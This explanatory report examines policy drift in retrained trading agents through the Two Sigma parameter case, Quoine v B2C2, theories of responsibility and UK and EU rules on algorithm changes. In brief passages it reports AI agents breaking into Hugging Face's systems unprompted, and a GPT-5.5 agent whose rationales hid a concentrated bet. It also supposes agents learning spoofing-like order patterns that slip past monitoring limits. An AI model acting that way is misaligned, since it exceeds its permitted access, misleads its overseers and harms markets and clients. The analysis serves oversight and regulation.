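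An agent's stated reasons for its trades can also leave out the main risk. In another of Xue's experiments, GPT-5.5 divided money among 51 stocks and assigned a combined weight of 1.6 to Alphabet's two classes of shares, which move almost identically. It justified each as a separate stock with good momentum. A reader who checked each reason separately could find both sensible and miss that the two positions were a single bet larger than the whole portfolio. The risk layer cut their combined weight to less than 0.1.

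A written rule is more dependable when it specifies a calculation. In September 2025, one of *EvolveTrade*'s evolved policies required the agent to score each stock with a formula, convert the scores into weights and apply caps. The formula added points for a high Sharpe ratio and for momentum, and subtracted 0.2 times a measure of volatility and 0.8 times a drawdown penalty. A language model chose those two numbers, which set how heavily risk counts against a stock, but a person can see and change them. A firm can also run the formula itself and check whether the agent's positions match. For a rule such as "reduce exposure when the outlook is uncertain", the firm would have to run the same model several times with each of the old and new texts and compare the positions.

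## Two Sigma and the unapproved parameter changes in its live trading models

Between November 2021 and August 2023, a researcher at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that manages about $60 billion, changed stored parameters in 14 live trading models without approval, which changed the firm's trades. Retraining can have a similar effect, but this was not policy drift, because a person made every change and retraining played no part. The authorities have charged the researcher.

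### What a decorrelation parameter controls

Zuckerman and Chung (2023), in *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal*, describe models made of thousands of lines of Java code that turn data into the predictions behind Two Sigma's trades. The firm uses many such models at once. If two of them rely on the same pattern, adding their forecasts counts it twice, and the firm trades more of a stock than it meant to. A decorrelation parameter controls how much of this overlap the system removes.

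Two Sigma's own formula may be more elaborate, but a simple version is

$$h = g - k f$$

Here f is the forecast of an established model, A, and g is the raw forecast of a newer model, B. The parameter k sets how much of A's forecast the system subtracts, and h is what B then contributes.

Suppose A forecasts a gain of 1.0 per cent for stock X. B's raw forecast for X is a gain of 0.9 per cent, of which 0.8 percentage points repeat A's forecast and 0.1 are new. For stock Y, A forecasts no change and B forecasts a gain of 0.5 per cent. The firm buys $10 million of a stock for each percentage point of combined forecast.

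| | Combined forecast for X | Position in X | Position in Y | Share of the money in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.8 | 1.1% | $11m | $5m | 69% |
| k = 0 | 1.9% | $19m | $5m | 79% |

Setting k to zero makes the position in X almost three-quarters larger and the portfolio more concentrated, although neither model has learned anything new. It also increases trading. If A's forecast for X flips from +1 to −1 per cent, the firm has to sell $36 million of the stock, up from $20 million with the correction in place. A firm that trades only when its target has moved far enough would also trade more often.

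The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, alleges that changes by the former Two Sigma researcher Jian Wu made the models effectively replicate the forecasts of other models at the firm. Two Sigma then bought and sold securities in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies, according to the SEC's summary of its complaint, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025).

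Removing the correction also makes B look more accurate if A is good, because B's forecasts now include whatever A gets right. The SEC alleges that Wu told the firm his models were producing unique forecasts and earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Wu's pay, by his own figures, was $4.2 million for 2020, $2.8 million for 2021 and about $23 million for 2022.

### From the first warnings to the discovery

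Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that the SEC's January 2025 order traced the weakness to where Two Sigma stored its parameters. The code for live models was in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. As the models needed more parameters, researchers began storing them in a separate database, celFS, and linking them to the code. Researchers and other staff had full access to that database, so they could change how a live model behaved without changing the Jar.

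Employees had recognised the problem by March 2019 and alerted senior management. Several people, including one of the founders, proposed solutions, but the firm could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer called the arrangement "dangerous" and wrote that efforts to restrict write access were under way. By then, according to the SEC, the changes to the 14 models had been going on for about two months.

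The firm finally acted after an employee accidentally overwrote the parameters of several models, which it restored before the market opened. It limited write access to certain engineers and required everyone else to ask for changes in writing. Under the new system, the researcher continued to change the 14 models by submitting requests that engineers carried out.

Two Sigma's executives learned of the changes in the summer of 2023. Zuckerman and Chung report that some of the models had become more correlated with one another than expected, which led executives to Wu. Global Trading adds that the firm began monitoring the database only that August and then identified the changes.

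Two Sigma told clients that, because of the changes, certain funds had earned $450 million more than they otherwise would have and others $170 million less. The funds that gained included ones in which the firm's executives and employees invest, while clients bore most of the losses. The SEC later put the gains at more than $400 million and the losses at $165 million, which the firm repaid.

### What is settled and what is still alleged

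Two Sigma's two advisory businesses settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying its findings. Each accepted a censure and agreed to pay a $45 million penalty, for a total of $90 million. The SEC had found that the firm lacked adequate written policies for its models and failed to supervise its staff. The penalties also covered an unrelated violation, in which the firm required departing employees to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

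The case against Wu is unproven. The SEC filed its civil complaint on 11 September 2025, and federal prosecutors announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Wu did more than alter parameters. It alleges that he waited until the firm had approved and released his models before covertly changing them, tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and, when the firm discovered the changes, made more of them to hide the earlier ones.

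Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In December 2023 he asked a New York state court to make Two Sigma name the people who had spoken about him to investors and journalists, so that he could claim defamation. According to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*, he argued that he only developed models, while the portfolio management and trading group decided whether to use them and how much weight to give each. He also maintained that researchers regularly changed their models without approval, and that no formal policy required approval. He blamed any loss on the firm's "abysmally weak controls".

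In his petition, he does not dispute that he altered the parameters, but he states that Two Sigma "had no policy or practice covering the changes that petitioner made". The disagreement is over whether he was allowed to make the changes, why he made them, and who is to blame for the results.

The SEC's findings against the firm support part of Wu's defence, since they confirm that access was open and the policies were inadequate. But they don't rebut the allegations of concealment, which, if proven, would be hard to reconcile with routine maintenance. Wu's point about the portfolio group is also weaker than it looks, because if the group wrongly believed the models were producing unique forecasts, it set the models' weights based on false information.

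His motive is in dispute too. Two Sigma told clients that he wanted to raise his pay. People familiar with the situation told Zuckerman and Chung that he was trying to improve the firm's performance, which would have helped his career and pay as well. One person close to the matter said he had adjusted only how the models were calibrated, which can be seen as more routine than changing a model. Aaron Brown, a veteran of quantitative finance with no knowledge of the case, told the reporters that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for both kinds of change.

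Wu's petition ended in March 2024, and the firm dismissed him that year. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the charges, and West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports that they are seeking forfeiture of his Manhattan apartment. He is presumed innocent of the criminal charges, as Investment Executive noted at the time. News outlets appear to have reported no arrest, trial or judgment since.

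### Why the changes went unnoticed

Open access explains only the changes made before the restriction. After it, each change required a written request that someone could have refused, but the SEC found that the researcher knew, from his understanding of the process, that nobody would review the requests in substance. An engineer who receives a request to replace one number with another can check that the right number went into the right place. To judge the change's effect on risk, the engineer would need to know how the parameter affects the forecast, how the forecast affects the portfolio, and what positions would result. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the requests included that information.

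The financial results did not reveal the changes either. The firm's figures imply a net gain of about $280 million across all funds. The $170 million of losses was less than 0.3 per cent of the assets under management and was spread over many months, although it was a larger share of the assets of the funds that bore it. The losses were measured against what the funds would have earned under the unchanged models, so a fund could have made money every month and still have been among the losers. Its managers could not have seen the shortfall without recalculating its trades with the old parameters.

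The change was far easier to see in the forecasts. In the simple example, suppose the new part of B's forecasts varies three-quarters as much as the part that repeats A. Setting k to zero then raises the correlation between the two models' outputs from zero to 0.8. With independent forecasts for 1,000 stocks, chance moves a measured correlation by only about 0.03, so anyone who compared the outputs would see the jump on the first day. The real changes may have been smaller or more gradual, but a correlation eventually revealed them.

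In March 2023, Two Sigma disclosed that a rift between its founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, had left its management committee unable to agree on several topics. Wu blamed the missing policy on that conflict. It may have contributed, but firms whose founders get along can also leave a database open.

### The same change from a Sunday-night job

Now suppose a retraining job sets k. Every Sunday night the job refits model B on the past year of data and keeps the version whose own forecasts would have been most accurate. In one such year, A's forecasts were worthless, so subtracting them made B more accurate and the job set k at 0.8. A later window includes a period when A forecast well. Subtracting its forecasts now makes B less accurate, so the job sets k at 0. On Monday morning the firm's target position in X rises from $11 million to $19 million, exactly as it would if a researcher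 had typed in the new value.

Afterwards, an investigator opens the job's log, which is a thorough one.

| Entry in the log | What an investigator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which days entered and left the window | Whether anyone expected them to change the positions |
| Code version | Nobody edited the program | Why its output changed |
| Seed | Which random choices the run used | What other seeds would have produced |
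| Schedule | The job started on time, under an automatic account | Whether anyone was watching |
| Approver | Who authorised the weekly job, and when | What range of results that person had in mind |
| Old and new parameters | k fell from 0.8 to 0 | Whether anyone wanted the larger position |

With these records, the investigator can trace much of the technical cause. If rerunning the job on the previous week's data brings k back to 0.8, the new data caused the change, whereas if changing only the seed does so, the cause was chance in training. Sometimes the jump appears only when the new data and the new seed are combined, so it can't be divided between them. A seed alone may not reproduce a run, so the firm also has to keep the trained parameters.

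In this example, the comparison of old and new parameters is easy to interpret because a single number controls the overlap. With a neural network, the investigator would have to run both versions on the same market data to discover that the position in X had grown.

At Two Sigma, the altered parameters could be traced to a person. Investigators could then ask what he knew, compare what he told the firm with what the models did, and examine how his pay was set. A court can decide whether to accept the prosecutors' account of his motive. The retraining log shows an automatic account and a higher accuracy score. The score explains why the program selected k = 0, but it does not justify holding $19 million of X, because it does not account for how much B overlaps with A or how large the firm's position will be.

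The contrast is only partial. Nobody alleges that Wu set out to concentrate client funds in particular stocks. The portfolio group set the weights, and the new risk may have been a side effect of making the models look better. But Wu understood the models when he altered the parameter that kept their forecasts distinct, and someone could have asked him beforehand how the change would affect the trades. With the Sunday job, nobody decided to alter the parameter, so the log cannot contain anyone's choice of the new level of risk.

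### Did the person who scheduled the job choose the risk?

One could reply that whoever scheduled the job made the choice, because that person knew the job would change the model every week and allowed the results to go live without review.

Senior managers at Two Sigma had known since early 2019 that staff could alter live parameters, and they let this continue. The SEC still did not treat them as having chosen the changes to the 14 models. It charged Wu with making the changes and faulted the firm for poor controls and supervision. Sanjay Wadhwa, then acting director of the SEC's enforcement division, said of the firm in a statement quoted by Investment Executive, "Doing nothing for years is not the answer." The SEC's approach counts against the argument that tolerating a process means choosing whatever it produces. After a harmful retraining run, a regulator could still fault a firm's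 controls, but it would have no one like Wu to charge with making the change.

The reply is more convincing if the approver knew what the job could produce. Suppose the firm had first run the job on 100 past Sundays and found that k ranged from 0 to 0.8, giving positions in X between $11 million and $19 million. Someone who saw those figures and signed has accepted a $19 million position, even without knowing when it would come. If k had always stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 in those runs, the largest position would have been $12 million, and the signature could hardly count as accepting $19 million. An investigator can tell these cases apart if the log stores the tested range with the signature. The range also has to be fairly narrow, because an approver who accepts any position from zero to $100 million has made little choice about risk.

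The scheduler may also be the wrong person to ask. Someone else chose the one-year training window, and a third person decided to score B on its own accuracy without counting its overlap with A. In this example, the scoring rule contributed most to the larger position. Its designer may have written it years earlier, for a model that had no others to overlap with, and may since have left. The firm is answerable for all of these decisions, but none of them was about how much of X to hold.

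The reply is entirely right in one situation, which an ordinary log would not reveal. A researcher who wants more risk, or a better-looking test result, can run the job many times with different seeds or training windows and release the run they prefer. If beta varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 20 runs will on average be about 0.19 above the mean. The released run would have a valid seed, unchanged code and genuine data, and would look like any other Sunday's run. To expose the choice, the firm has to record every run, including the discarded ones, and who started it, in a log the researcher cannot edit.

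## Quoine v B2C2 and whose knowledge counts when a program trades

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. At Two Sigma, investigators could ask what the researcher who changed the parameters had known. In April 2017, programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange made 13 trades that no human knew about until afterwards. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal decided that what counted was the knowledge of the person who wrote the program. That decision is hard to apply to a policy that retraining has replaced many times.

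### How Ether came to sell at 250 times its price

Quoine ran the exchange and was its main market maker, making about 98 per cent of the market-making trades by its own estimate. Its Quoter Program fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make a matching change to the Quoter Program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ether for Bitcoin. Over the next six days, the existing orders dwindled.

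Two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with Ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange monitored such loans by calculating the cost of closing the customer's position at the prices then on offer. That cost jumped on 19 April because so few orders were left, and the exchange's software automatically began buying Ether for both customers at the best available price.

The best available price came from B2C2, another market maker. Its program normally worked out prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, a director called Maxime Boonen, had added a fixed "deep price" of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for the program to use when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin per Ether. B2C2 sold roughly 309 Ether, worth about 12 Bitcoin at that rate, for 3,093 Bitcoin.

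Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued and won in 2019. On appeal, four of the five judges agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, but the court overturned the earlier finding that Quoine had held the Bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party ought to have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that party also behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show what B2C2 knew, even though nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades.

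B2C2's program was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop responses of its own. The majority therefore looked at what Boonen, who wrote it, had known. They asked whether, when he set the deep price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They also counted anything that he, or anyone running the program, learned before the trades took place, so a person who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been unaware of the fault when the program was written.

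Two legal scholars, Low and Mik, had objected that a programmer cannot know about a future mistake. They also saw that counting only knowledge at the moment of the trade would be worse, because anyone who traded by program would escape the rule altogether. The Court of Appeal answered that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, not its details.

On the evidence, Boonen had not. He knew that the order book might empty and that his program would then offer the deep price, but he thought a trade at that price unlikely. He had chosen that price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The judges accepted that this was opportunistic but found nothing sinister in it.

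The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contracts. The result therefore did not rest entirely on the analysis of Boonen's knowledge.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, objected to judging a trade by what a programmer believed at least ten months earlier, without regard to the market on the day. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. He found the answer plain, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm B2C2 or anyone else. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think that people who trade through them accept the results of every malfunction. The same trades could have happened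 with nobody at fault, for instance if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

The majority called this kind of hypothetical "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen a way of trading that gave neither of them a final chance to check the terms. In their view, the email showed only what Boonen thought after the event. The majority's approach also has the practical advantage of giving later buyers certainty. B2C2's program had already sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

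Mance's test would be easier to apply to a learned agent, because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew in advance. But it helps only when the error is obvious from the trade itself. An agent that has doubled its exposure in volatile markets still buys and sells at ordinary prices, so a reasonable trader looking at its trades would see nothing wrong.

### A price that nobody chose

The trial judge expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal stated its rule for deterministic algorithms. Both courts left open whose mental state matters when a non-deterministic system makes a contract with no human involved, and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* addresses that question.

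The majority's reasoning seems to require that a program's output be traceable to something a person decided, such as Boonen's choice of the number 10, so determinism is not quite the right dividing line. A neural network with fixed parameters that always takes its top-rated action meets only half of the court's definition. It gives the same output for the same input, but training produced its responses and no programmer specified them. A hand-written program that picks at random between two prices meets only the other half, because its output varies but its author knows both prices.

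Suppose a firm retrains a market-making agent every week and rewards it only for profit. The training data include a few trades in which someone accepted an absurdly high offer in a nearly empty order book, and after one retraining the agent starts to post such offers. The engineer wrote the training procedure three years and about 150 retrainings ago. She knew the reward, the data sources and the position limits, but she never chose or saw a price. Under the majority's test, the engineer's knowledge counts, and she did not know that only mistaken traders would accept the offers and was not trying to exploit them. A customer's claim would fail more clearly than Quoine's defence did, because Boonen at least knew his price. Yet the agent has learned to profit from other people's mistakes, which is what Quoine accused Boonen of planning.

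The judgment offers some protection against this result. Knowledge counts up to the moment of the trade, so the firm would know about the offers if an employee saw them in a test report and let the agent carry on. On its own, this rule would favour firms that never look. Singapore's courts partly correct this by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but a firm that never thought to check is not wilfully blind. Against such a firm, the customer would have to show that a reasonable firm would have known about the offers and that this one behaved unconscionably. What a reasonable firm would have known depends partly on how much testing regulators require.

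A court could instead treat each retraining as a new act of programming. The relevant date for assessing knowledge would then move from three years ago to last Sunday night, when the retraining ran with no person present whose knowledge the court could assess.

The firm cannot use the same lack of knowledge to escape its own trades. The Court of Appeal held that a contract forms when one program accepts another's offer, even if neither side knows the terms. It said the parties were content to abide by what their programs did, at least within the programmed parameters. For a learned agent, those parameters might be little more than its position limits. If retraining has led the agent to take more risk within them, the firm will probably have to honour every trade.

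### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more general version of this argument in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they control it, and control requires some ability to predict what it will do. The maker or operator of a machine that keeps learning cannot, in principle, predict its behaviour, so they lack that control and it would be unjust to blame them. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

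The argument depends on how much a person must be able to predict to be responsible. As in the answer to the Nostradamus objection, a person can foresee a type of outcome without foreseeing the instance. An engineer who has run the retraining job on many past dates knows the usual range of results, so the responsibility gap is limited to outcomes outside any range a careful firm would have found.

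Many critics reply that the blame lies in the decision to deploy, because somebody chose to release a system whose behaviour they couldn't predict. This is persuasive against a firm that ran no tests. But if the firm tested thoroughly and was unlucky, deploying the agent may have been reasonable, and then there is little to blame anyone for.

Others point out that people still control a program after releasing it, so they can be at fault for failing to monitor it. The majority's view that knowledge counts up to the time of the trade fits this well. But people can be blamed only for missing what they could have noticed in time. The 13 trades were finished before anyone at B2C2 saw them, and policy drift can go unnoticed while the market is calm.

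Strict liability avoids the problem of knowledge by making a party pay for harm regardless of what it knew. Employers already pay for many wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employers did nothing wrong, and a legislature could apply a similar rule to trading agents. It would have to define the harm, since investors accept that funds sometimes lose money. It could compare the results with what the previous model would have earned, which is how Two Sigma calculated its clients' losses. A firm that keeps its validated version could make the same calculation after a retraining. Strict liability would compensate the clients and give the firm a reason to limit policy drift, but it would not identify anyone who deserves blame, so it would close only the financial part of Matthias's responsibility gap.

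### Market offences without a guilty mind

Some offences require a particular state of mind, which American lawyers call scienter. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can trade on them, usually to mislead other traders. An agent trained for profit could learn to place large buy orders, sell as the price rises, and then cancel the buy orders. This would look the same from outside as deliberate spoofing, though no person had meant to mislead anyone.

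In September 2026 Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether there is a substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to an attack in which OpenAI's agents, without human instruction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hall had argued in June that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why", according to Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026). The log of a retraining job can omit both who made a decision and why.

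Prosecuting the company instead of a person does not remove the difficulty, because a company's criminal liability in the United States depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains this rule and adds that even if the law treated an AI agent as capable of intent, investigators probably could not establish that intent by examining the agent's workings. This may be less of an obstacle for a trading policy than for a person, because investigators can run the policy on thousands of recorded order books and see when it places and cancels orders. Courts infer human intent from similar patterns. But the pattern would show only what the policy does, and the prosecutor would still have to attribute the intent to a person.

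A regulator could avoid the issue by charging the firm with poor supervision, as the SEC did with Two Sigma. Hall wants more than that, and Davis Polk reports that he favours prompt action by Congress over the trial-and-error enforcement that American regulators tried with cryptocurrency. His concern covers only a small part of policy drift, because taking more market risk is not in itself an offence.

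Courts may soon have to say more about agents' conduct outside the securities markets. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). California followed in November, and OpenAI complained that the state's lawsuit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

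### Senior managers' accountability in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a financial firm has areas of responsibility defined in advance. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can act against the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it, even if nobody intended the trade in question. It is hard to say what steps are reasonable when the manager oversees a policy that no one can interpret.

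In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, which criticised regulators for a "wait and see" approach. The committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes this as guidance on how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* describes it as guidance on the level of assurance expected from them. These could be very different duties for a retrained agent, because a manager who cannot understand the network can still insist on seeing how the new policy's positions differ from the old one's before the new policy goes live.

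In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice based partly on its supervisory work. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Other lawyers expected the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it had found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If Rundle and these lawyers are right, the FCA could act against some managers before they know what standard applies.

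The FCA set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. A manager who approves weekly retraining therefore cannot pass responsibility to the agent. But that doesn't settle how much evidence about each new policy would count as reasonable steps.

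## The EU supervisor's 2026 guidance on retraining trading algorithms

Regulation partly determines how thoroughly a firm should examine a retrained agent before release. In the European Union, a binding regulation requires a designated person to authorise substantial updates to a trading algorithm, and guidance from February 2026 lists retraining among the changes that may call for new tests. Firms still largely decide whether a particular retraining is important enough to count.

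### The binding rules

The EU regulates trading algorithms through MiFID II, its main law on investment services and markets. A firm engages in algorithmic trading when a computer algorithm sets any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. The detailed requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6.

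ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets the definition of algorithmic trading widely, to include machine-learning models that influence an order's details without placing the order. The rules apply even if a trader confirms each order, because the algorithm has still chosen the price or size. They don't apply to a model that only identifies an opportunity, provided that no algorithm executes the trade. The price-forecasting networks that the AFM found at Dutch trading firms would therefore normally be covered.

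RTS 6 requires the firm to check before release, in an environment separate from live trading, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in stressed markets. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment and each "substantial update". A designated person must also review any material change to the live systems before it is made, and larger changes need a deeper review. For every material change to its trading software, the firm must record the date, what changed, who made the change and who approved it.

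After a Sunday-night retraining job, the firm will struggle to say who made the change, because nobody chose the new parameters.

Once a year, the firm must also assess its algorithms and approval procedures. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. A firm that retrains weekly releases about 52 policies between reports, so the review can examine the retraining procedure but hardly each policy. For the accompanying stress test, the firm must run its systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. This tests whether the computers can keep up, but not how much the agent would hold in a crash.

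### What counts as a material change

ESMA counts a change as material if it could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it takes or whether it complies with the rules. Firms have to timestamp, approve and record every material change, and test the algorithm afterwards. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the definition broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. Taken literally, the definition covers every retraining of a learned agent, since a firm retrains an agent to change its behaviour.

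Elsewhere the briefing is less strict, calling it good practice to "consider retesting" after changes such as new decision rules, new markets, different risk limits, a new data supplier, and retraining or modifying machine-learning components. A firm that considers retesting can decide against it. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, which implies that some recalibrations are too small to be material on their own.

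The most workable reading is that each retraining calls for an assessment, and that full testing follows if the assessment finds a material change. A firm can roughly judge the size of a programmer's edit from the number of lines changed and their place in the program, but it can't judge the size of a retraining by inspecting a neural network's parameters. It has to run the old and new versions on the same market data, which is already much of the testing it hoped to avoid by classifying the change as immaterial. The firm faces the same difficulty in applying the rule that the depth of a review should match the size of the change.

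ESMA does not specify how firms should watch for small changes that add up, over what period, or how much total change is too much. A firm that compares each version only with the one before it may never find a material change, even if the agent has moved far from the validated version.

The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it. It could still affect them because ESMA encourages national supervisors to use it in inspections. A supervisor that adopts ESMA's definition could conclude that a firm broke RTS 6 itself by releasing a materially changed agent without testing it.

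### Outside suppliers and the AI Act

A firm that trades with someone else's algorithm remains fully and solely responsible for following the rules. ESMA expects the firm to understand how the supplier designed and tested the algorithm, to have access to the test records, and to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

If a firm's trading agent runs on a rented language model, the supplier might update the model without changing its name. ESMA's list of changes includes replacing a supplier but not this kind of update, which still fits the general definition because it may alter how the agent trades. The firm can't timestamp or approve an update it doesn't know about, so it would need a contract that guarantees advance notice or a fixed version.

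The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, currently adds few requirements for trading algorithms. Its strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to uses on a high-risk list, which does not include AI-based algorithmic trading. That could change, since the list is subject to annual review. Some transparency duties may apply if a system interacts directly with the public.

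Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA therefore asks national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their annual self-assessments. It also expects a firm to be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. For a neural network whose parameters nobody can interpret, the practical way to do this is probably to show how its positions respond to different market conditions.

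### Hard blocks and real-time monitoring

Firms must also set limits on live orders. ESMA lists five kinds: a permitted price range, a maximum value per order, a maximum volume per order, a maximum number of messages to the exchange, and a limit on repeated automatic execution. A hard block stops any order that exceeds one of these limits. Traders cannot lift it themselves, even with someone else's consent, and any change to the limit should involve risk management and compliance. A soft block has a lower threshold and only warns the trader, who can override it. When an algorithm splits a large order into pieces, the firm should apply its limits to the total as well as to each piece.

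While the agent trades, the trader in charge and a risk team independent of that trader must both monitor it in real time for unexpected activity and signs of disorderly trading. In response to an alert, they can cancel orders, withdraw from a market or switch the algorithm off. The emergency "kill" function that RTS 6 requires cancels unexecuted orders but does not sell what the agent already holds.

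These controls work well against errors, such as an order with three extra zeros or a program stuck in a loop, but a retrained agent can take much more risk without sending any erroneous orders. ESMA developed its guidance on the controls from a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

Suppose an agent holds $4 million of shares at the start of a volatile week. Under the old policy, it buys and sells equally often. The new policy sends the same number of orders of the same size, but slightly more are purchases. For simplicity, assume prices stay level during the week.

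| | Limit | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each order | $50,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Largest distance from the market price | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Orders per day | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Purchases and sales per day | None | 100 and 100 | 110 and 90 |
| Net purchases per day | None | $0 | $800,000 |
| Holding after five days | $10 million | $4 million | $8 million |

The agent's exposure has doubled, so a 5 per cent fall in the shares it holds would now cost $400,000 instead of $200,000, yet no order came close to a limit. The rule on split orders doesn't catch the change either, because the agent never planned one large purchase but made many small decisions that mostly favoured buying. ESMA also expects firms to count how often their blocks trigger, but that count is zero under both policies.

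Only the limit on the total holding could have stopped the build-up. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits on a strategy's positions before they deploy it, and a limit of $5 million would have been enough in this example. But if the agent normally holds $9 million in calm markets and cuts back to $4 million in volatile ones, the firm needs a limit above $9 million, which would not stop the new policy from holding $8 million in a volatile market.

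A limit on value also does not account for what the agent holds. If retraining leads it to swap $4 million of shares with a beta of 0.5 for $4 million of shares with a beta of 1.5, the value of the holding stays the same, but the average loss when the index falls 5 per cent rises from $100,000 to $300,000.

Firms are also supposed to monitor their market risk after trades go through, so a risk manager would see the $8 million. But it is below the limit and could look like a normal response to the week's prices. To recognise it as policy drift, the risk manager would need to know that the old policy would have held $4 million.

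### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money, were complying with it. Most firms defined a material change clearly and consistently, but some had not clearly documented a definition. The FCA also found cases where the board received no management information about newly deployed algorithms. It did not publish how many firms had each weakness.

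The stronger firms did more than the rules require. Some had a senior manager approve every change, material or not, which removes the need to classify changes before approval. Others looked for changes they should have treated as material but hadn't. This search suits retrained agents because their changes are easy to misjudge, but it may find a mistake only after the agent has started trading.

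The firms' tests also varied. Some replayed past periods of market stress and promptly added new ones, while others used simulations that were unsophisticated or covered too few kinds of market. If retraining changes an agent's behaviour only in volatile markets, only tests that include such markets can detect the change. Firms also sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely, but these would not reveal such a change in a calm week.

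The FCA reported no findings specific to retraining or machine learning, so the review doesn't show whether any of the ten firms would treat a weekly retraining as a material change.

### British and American guidance for banks

In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, warned about small changes in almost the same words as ESMA. According to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), its draft guidance had a separate clause on models that recalibrate themselves. Some respondents objected that recalculating performance tests automatically would take a lot of computing and might be impractical for some models, including those used in algorithmic trading. The PRA merged the clause into its general guidance on model changes but still expected firms to manage the risk that small recalibrations add up.

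In *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, the PRA asks banks to test material changes to their models, including changes that build up over time in models that adapt by themselves. The test should compare the model's output before and after the change with actual outcomes. ESMA's briefing, by contrast, names no method. SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 and is still in force. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended it in April 2026 only to clarify that meeting its expectations is not a condition for approval of a bank's internal models. SS1/23 applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it does not cover a trading firm without that permission.

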